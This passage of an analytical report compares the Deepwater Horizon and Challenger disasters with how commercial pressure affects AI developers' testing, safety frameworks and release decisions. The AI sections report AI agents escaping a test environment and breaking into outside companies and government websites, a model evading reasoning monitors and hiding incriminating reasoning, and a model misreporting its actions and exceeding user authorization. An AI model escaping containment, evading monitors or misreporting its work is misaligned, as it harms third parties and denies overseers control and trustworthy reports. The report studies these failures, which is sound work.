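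| Decision | Who made it | Did it save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred type | BP on shore | Yes |
| Not waiting for the cement test or redesigning the mixture | Halliburton on shore, perhaps with BP | Yes |
| Not running a cement log | BP on shore | Yes |
| Using leftover materials as a fluid in the pressure test | BP on shore | Yes |
| Removing mud from the riser before setting the second plug | BP on shore | Unclear |
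| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval | Unclear |
| Installing no other physical barrier | BP on shore | Yes |
| Not investigating the odd pressure readings further | BP on the rig, perhaps with Transocean | Yes |
| Bypassing the monitored tanks and doing other jobs while removing mud | Transocean on the rig, perhaps with BP | Yes |

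BP's staff on shore made six of these decisions, and the company may have had a part in all nine. So although three large firms were involved, much of the protection depended on BP.

One reason contractors didn't object more is that BP was the customer. A technician from another contractor described the usual attitude as "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Halliburton warned BP about the centralizers, but it never pointed out that the plan called for little cement, slow pumping and no log to check the cement. Its engineer later said that recommending a log wasn't Halliburton's role and that nobody had asked him.

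BP also controlled much of the information the others needed. Its engineers knew that the cement job had been difficult but did not tell the people who ran the pressure test, apparently including one of BP's own senior men, who was on his first stint on the rig. The Commission concluded that these people assumed the well couldn't be leaking and looked for explanations that fitted. The test was supposed to catch bad cement, but they interpreted its results without knowing how likely bad cement was. In the worked example, the outside layer that relies on the developer's information has the same weakness.

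Each company also treated the others as a backup, much as in Sagan's account of social shirking. BP said after the blowout that it had relied on Halliburton's expertise, but it had earlier doubted the Halliburton engineer on the well enough to ask for a replacement. BP's men on the rig deferred to Anderson's experience, while Transocean later argued that its crew were "tradesmen" who weren't competent to interpret the test. Halliburton has argued that its job was to pump the cement as BP directed.

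The companies' checks failed together because BP decided what the contractors did and much of what they knew. Money probably wasn't the cause, because the companies had different incentives. BP paid Transocean by the day, except for some long repairs, so a few more days on the well would have cost BP far more than Transocean. This matters for AI because an outside tester with its own budget can still depend on the developer for its instructions and much of its information.

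Some failures came from BP's contractors, however. Four months before the blowout, gas had entered the riser of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after a barrier that had passed a similar pressure test gave way. Transocean wrote up the lessons, including a warning that tested barriers can fail, but it seems nobody on the Deepwater Horizon saw them. Halliburton was also largely responsible for how it handled its laboratory tests. The barriers at Macondo therefore failed together because of a common cause and some separate faults that happened to coincide with it.

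### Whether anyone traded safety for money

The investigators did not find that BP knowingly risked lives to save money. The Commission wrote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Almost everyone involved denied that cost or time pressure had affected them. They also had other reasons for many of their choices, such as the fragile rock or the fear that casing would get stuck. Even waiting for more centralizers carried some risk, because it meant leaving the hole without casing for longer.

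The list of nine decisions can't settle the question either, because the Commission chose decisions that raised the risk and may have saved time. A fair test would also count the occasions when the team spent time on safety, such as when it stopped drilling early or repeated the pressure test.

The Chief Counsel's team still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had influenced decisions, consciously or not. Rasmussen's model doesn't require anyone to deliberately trade safety for time or money, so the witnesses' testimony is weak evidence for it, since the model is consistent with their denials and would have been consistent with admissions too. What BP measured and rewarded is better evidence.

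Senior drilling staff had salaries above $200,000 and could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000. The bonuses depended partly on evaluations of their performance, including drilling speed and cost against budget. Safety came first on the evaluation forms, but BP measured it mostly by injuries and safety meetings, which reveal little about the risk of a blowout. The team's risk register for Macondo covered only how risks would affect time and cost. In 2009, Guide's supervisor praised him for having "championed the every dollar counts culture", though he also told Guide to bring safety performance up to the level of drilling performance. Guide's earlier wells had been among BP's fastest without a disaster like this one, so the incentives alone can't explain what happened. But they didn't reward anyone for spending ten more hours on a barrier that might never be needed.

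Responsibility was also unclear. At the beginning of April, BP split the engineers and the operations staff into separate chains of command, with no shared manager below the head of drilling for the whole Gulf of Mexico. On April 17, Guide wrote to his new boss, David Sims, that the men on the rig said they were "flying by the seat of our pants" because of last-minute changes. He asked what his own authority was. Sims answered that he was about to leave for dance practice, that they could talk in the afternoon, and that some late changes were unavoidable. Sims later said he had taken the message as temporary frustration. When BP's investigators asked who was responsible for making sure the team met the company's drilling safety standards, one senior engineer did not know.

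BP had people from outside the project rigorously review a well's design before drilling began, but this review did not continue during drilling. Once drilling started, changes to the approved well plan needed formal approval, but changes to procedures, such as when to remove the mud, did not. The Macondo team used the approval process for only three decisions after the Deepwater Horizon took over the drilling. Nearly every decision that the Chief Counsel's team linked to the blowout came during this phase, when each day cost about $1 million and the Macondo team could make most changes without asking anyone outside it.

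## Commercial pressure on AI testing, thresholds and release rules

Delays at Macondo added to BP's costs, whereas an AI developer that delays a model mainly loses sales. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), said that a developer earns back much of the cost of training a leading model in the few months after its release. Rivals then catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up part of a short earning period. Ball was criticizing government limits on access to new models, which gave him a reason to stress the cost. But if he is roughly right, most safeguards can be expensive because they can delay a release.

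### How the cost of delay reaches each safeguard

Testing is easy to cut short because it comes last. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. They can start early on an unfinished version, as the team in the invented six-week case did, or rely more on automated tests. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires automated tests for every covered model. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follow only if an internal advisory group asks for them. OpenAI gave its faster pace of releases as a reason for this approach. Automation may well improve testing, but OpenAI also treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a hurried test makes that bound less informative.

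Users dislike refusals and waiting, which puts pressure on a company to loosen its filters. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A strict filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones lets 50 dangerous requests through and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. A looser setting that catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.05% lets 200 through and blocks about 5,000. The company will probably notice the 45,000 fewer mistaken refusals, but it may never find out about the 150 extra dangerous requests.

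Developers design filters to keep delays short. Under the October 2024 plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, quick filters check an answer as the model writes it, and heavier checks run afterwards so that users don't have to wait. This is sensible, but the user already has the answer by the time a heavier check finds something. When OpenAI was about to release a model called Astra in September 2026, it warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They could stop work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to keep adjusting them. Such adjustments could make a filter more accurate or merely more lenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

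Safety work also needs the same chips as training models and serving paying customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's models during training and testing at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. A company short of chips could free up a lot of computing power by monitoring less.

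Commercial pressure can also affect the judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold, the level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. When the evidence is this unclear, people who want to launch can read it favourably, as the men on the Deepwater Horizon did with the pressure test. Anthropic responded cautiously by publishing a report on sabotage risks that its verdict didn't require. A developer can also rewrite the threshold or make an exception to it because a rival has released something similar.

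### Reports of hurried testing

Most of the public evidence on compressed testing concerns OpenAI. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

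The same year, OpenAI faced a dispute over computing power. In July 2023, it had promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

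In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the newspaper's sources also alleged that OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

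In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed little risk to safety. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change gave testers more time for each round but let models go longer without testing, so it isn't clear whether it weakened or strengthened the safeguard.

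These reports are weaker evidence than the records of the Macondo investigators, who could compel testimony. The accounts of OpenAI come mostly from unnamed staff, and the company rejects their main conclusion. No developer publishes how many hours of testing each model gets, so outsiders can't check whether testing time has shrunk relative to the work. OpenAI's faster automated tests might explain part of the reduction, but they can't explain why a team that needed chips didn't get the ones the company had promised.

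### A simple model of a race

Competition can make developers cut safety even if they all care about avoiding disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is harmless with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

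A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the other team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. This would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety down to that level to stay ahead.

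With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster is 90%. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win. The follower never wins in these cases, but the threat that it might makes the leader reduce safety when its lead is smaller than the enmity.

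Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that sees a rival close behind knows it has to take risks to stay ahead, and AI developers show each other how close they are by publishing benchmark scores with each release.

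The model leaves out most of what might restrain a real company. Its teams run one race for one prize, and nobody makes agreements, regulates the teams or sues them. Real developers release many AI models, and an accident with one can lose them customers before the race is over. The 60% should therefore not be read as a forecast. But a real developer's margin of safety probably also depends partly on how far ahead it is, and its lead has nothing to do with how dangerous its AI model is.

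### Rules that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

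Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Since then, the policy has listed two sets of safeguards. The first contains what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its filters at least as strong as they were. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has promised to follow them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

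Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* magazine it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement.

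The argument has some force, and the race model supports part of it. But every developer can make it. If each believes that it is more careful than the others and that the world is safer if it stays in front, nobody pauses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite that presents its views as personal and not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Still, it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The company's right to revise the policy is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it broke a promise, but it also means that the old pause rule was a weaker barrier than it looked.

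Some later changes loosened Anthropic's policy and others tightened it. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so the policy now permits a pause where it could once require one. The same month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May 2025, Anthropic had loosened a security rule in a change it called minor. It amended a footnote so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, where previously it had exempted only those working under the influence of a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

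OpenAI took a different route. Until April 2025, it had said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. This limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. In the new version, OpenAI sorts models by capability, and it may release a model with "High" capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it sets three conditions:

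- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up

The last condition limits a race to the bottom, since OpenAI can't go below its rival, but it also ties the minimum to whichever rival is the least careful. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a dangerous model, that baseline rises, and an unchanged safeguard may start to look sufficient in an ordinary review, which requires no announcement about rivals.

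Experts disagreed about the 2025 update. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Under the update, these models ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original model was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

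Google DeepMind has a similar escape clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its least careful rival.

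Governments have begun to build on frontier safety frameworks, which GovAI notes served as a foundation for California's AI safety law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the California law by breaking its own commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A violation could cost a company millions of dollars. A law of this kind makes it risky for a developer to ignore its framework but leaves it free to amend the framework, so commercial pressure may increasingly lead developers to do that.

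### Stock-market listings

In August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected initial public offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A listing could add pressure because a company about to sell shares wants to show growth, and afterwards it must report results every quarter to investors who can sell at once if a release slips. If a delay lowers the share price, managers and staff who own shares lose money that day, so people in every department, including the safety teams, may come to have a personal stake in the launch date. The share price would then be a common cause in the sense of the worked example.

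Listing on a stock exchange could also help, because public companies have to tell investors about important risks and investors can sue if those statements are misleading. This gives executives a reason to keep safety claims accurate. However, BP, Transocean and Halliburton were all listed in 2010, and their duties to investors did not lead any of them to run a cement log before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

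There is no evidence yet of how a stock market listing affects AI safeguards. The clearest test so far is OpenAI, which slowed down while preparing to list.

### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company later said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

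On August 7, OpenAI separately announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

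By August 18, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

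| What the 2025 framework called for at the Critical level in cybersecurity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified standards for Critical safeguards | Paused some training and its largest run, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release | Isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra's use of tools |
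| An update to the framework before any model reaches this level, which OpenAI expected to make | Wrote on August 18 that it would revise the framework, and announced no new version in its release posts |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Judged on September 1 that the safeguards did so |

The framework required a halt on Critical models until OpenAI had defined adequate safeguards, but it never banned their release outright. OpenAI could end the halt by defining the safeguards. In its September 1 post, OpenAI said these had to cover both attacks by people using Astra and unauthorized harmful actions by Astra itself, but it gave no pass mark for either. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, decided when it applied and judged when it had complied, all within four weeks and with a finished product waiting.

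Still, this was a real sacrifice that OpenAI chose to make, and its measurements suggest that the work helped. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with the production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Management's decision strengthened several layers at once, much as a budget cut would have weakened them.

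One layer of safeguards, the monitoring of the model's written reasoning, got weaker with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI published this and released the model anyway, relying on better alignment, meaning that the model was less inclined to misbehave.

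In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. On September 28, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the model had become worse on two important measures. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized. Also on September 28, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

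This second delay is stronger evidence than the August halt. OpenAI had no accident with this model to explain away, and it gave up a planned release because its own tests gave bad results. It resumed frontier training after rebuilding its test environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found several weaknesses, including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. By November 17, OpenAI had published the safety documentation for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

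OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to be careful. Another break-in could have driven away customers or invited regulation. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. So commercial pressure doesn't always favour speed, and a developer that depends on scarce researchers has to take their worries seriously. Freedman also expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

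### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need a pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Neither company was stopping altogether, but each had reason to watch how the other used the time.

Their employees had already asked for help with this problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. In it, staff of the leading developers ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed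 too. The signers ask for preparations without calling for a slowdown now, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers one of the letter's main strengths.

Critics called the letter virtue signalling, naive about China and an attempt to capture regulators. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarizes. The last objection is partly right. OpenAI did slow down on its own, and a month later it released what it called the world's most intelligent model, so a developer with a lead can apparently bear a delay of a few weeks.

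A year-long halt would be different because, by Ball's account, it would outlast the period in which a model earns back its cost. In the race model, it would also use up any realistic lead. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without action by regulators. Chief executives have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them from trying. But even if they don't believe it, a developer that stopped for a year would have no way to make its rivals stop.

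Tools for verifying what competitors do matter more than signed commitments. Anthropic's promise to keep to its stricter recommendations applies only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed what a rival has done. Both rules depend on knowing what happens inside a competitor's company, and each developer now learns that mostly from what the competitor chooses to publish.

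## How risks become accepted through repeated success: Challenger and AI releases

Commercial pressure explains why managers might want to launch with a known fault, but not how competent engineers come to believe the fault is acceptable. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is an unusually good example of how this happens, because NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to record their reasons for flying before each launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the disaster to the seals in one joint of the right booster, and then to decisions about that joint going back to the 1970s.

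### The joint and its backup seal

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around each joint between cases to stop hot gas from escaping. Putty in front of the rings kept the heat away. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push on the putty, compressing the air behind it and forcing the first ring into the gap. If the first ring didn't seal, the second would seal in the same way. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

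In 1977, Thiokol pumped water into a booster case at high pressure to test its strength. The case held, but the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together as the designers had expected. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of protest for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

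The bending also kept the second ring from being an independent backup. As the pressure rose, the joint opened and the metal could pull away from the second ring. Thiokol estimated in 1985 that this ring would seal if needed within the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but that its chances fell after that and were slight after 330 milliseconds. The backup could therefore be relied on only if the first ring failed early, and cold made a late failure more likely because stiff rubber moves into place more slowly. In bench tests at 100°F, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Cold weather could thus make both rings fail, and a third ring in the same joint would probably have had the same weakness.

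NASA partly acknowledged this. In 1980 it classified the joint as having a backup, while noting in the same document that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The shuttle's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so NASA headquarters waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, about a week before the next flight. The official who signed the waiver denied any connection with that flight, but two others indicated that NASA had approved it so that the shuttle could fly. Many managers kept treating the second ring as a working backup, and Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

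### How damage became acceptable

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and the O-rings gave several warnings.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first O-ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory, and kept flying |
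| January 1985, at 53°F, the coldest launch until then | Gas had got past first rings, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the second had also eroded | Imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before every flight |

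NASA's standard loosened considerably in these four years. At first, no gas was to touch the rings. Then NASA accepted some erosion if the ring could survive it, with a margin of about 5%. It later decided the margin was larger because a test showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. After the 1985 flight with nearly twice the supposed maximum erosion, managers blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and continued flying.

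That remedy may have been part of the problem. Before launch, crews pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At higher pressures, the air blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between cases, but after the test pressure for these joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did. Managers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring. One safeguard was damaging another, much as Sagan warned in his account of redundancy.

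In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected the claim that there was a safety margin. Officials had argued that they had "a safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the ring's radius, and a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without cracking. He considered that a design failure, even though the bridge is still standing.

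Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with Thiokol. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA at first followed a similar rule but later counted only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that this might have been safe, but his example suggests that the faulty reasoning about the O-rings was not limited to one team.

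### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature would be about 26°F at liftoff. That evening they advised NASA by telephone not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals well, feared that the first ring would seal too late for the second to help.

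Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The participants compared only the flights with damage to the joints between cases, and these showed no obvious pattern with temperature between 53°F and 75°F. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a percent. When NASA had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. This comparison would have let him do so, though nobody could have used it to calculate how likely the joint was to fail at 26°F.

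Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, gave a reply that sounded reasonable. He said NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He recalled saying that with a 53°F minimum, the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

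Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening, and no engineer argued for it. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Mason and Lund, however, remembered a calm discussion of inconclusive evidence.

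Lund told the inquiry why he changed his mind about the launch. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. The burden of proof had reversed without anyone announcing it. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because ignorance about O-rings at 26°F stops a launch that engineers must prove safe but not one they must prove unsafe.

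The four most senior officials the Commission asked, including the launch director, had not known that Thiokol had objected. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### The "silent" safety staff

Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. The Rogers Commission titled one of its chapters "The Silent Safety Program" because, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency. Of his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

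NASA's safety staff had been stronger during the Apollo moon landings. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights, and its managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety staff shrank as the number of flights grew. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centres to report most safety problems and trends to the shuttle's central managers, because it considered these reports unproductive in the operational phase. NASA's confidence from past success left fewer people looking for trends and fewer managers hearing about them. Marshall's head of quality later said that the O-ring data "just jumps off the page at you" when presented in the right form.

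### Mistake or gamble

Diane Vaughan, who coined the term normalization of deviance, concluded in her 1996 book that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct, and she disagreed with the Commission on both facts and interpretation. She had begun her study expecting to find wrongdoing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

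By Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. They analysed each case of damage and got approval through the proper reviews, and each approval became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. Production pressure discouraged delay. Specialization and layers of reporting also kept people from seeing all the relevant information, though nobody was hiding it, which she called structural secrecy. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's top review, and the chart left out temperature. Feynman had compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, saying that the analysis and the safe flights had convinced people that flying was safe.

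The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it held that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, the philosopher Robert Allinson complained that she presented the decision as routine business by administrators following bureaucratic habit. It is hard to hold anyone responsible if nobody did anything unusual.

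Vaughan's account seems closer to the truth for the years of growing damage. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying under conditions like those of earlier flights. But some evidence fits her account badly. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell higher managers about the launch constraint that Mulloy imposed in 1985, but Marshall did not, and Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system while its engineers were still trying to fix it. One of those engineers told the Commission he had written the request "because I was asked to do it". By the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers knew that their own experts objected.

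After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. But on February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. All seven crew members died. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to see it mostly as a repair problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) blamed an organizational culture rooted in the agency's history and found that the pattern behind Challenger had returned.

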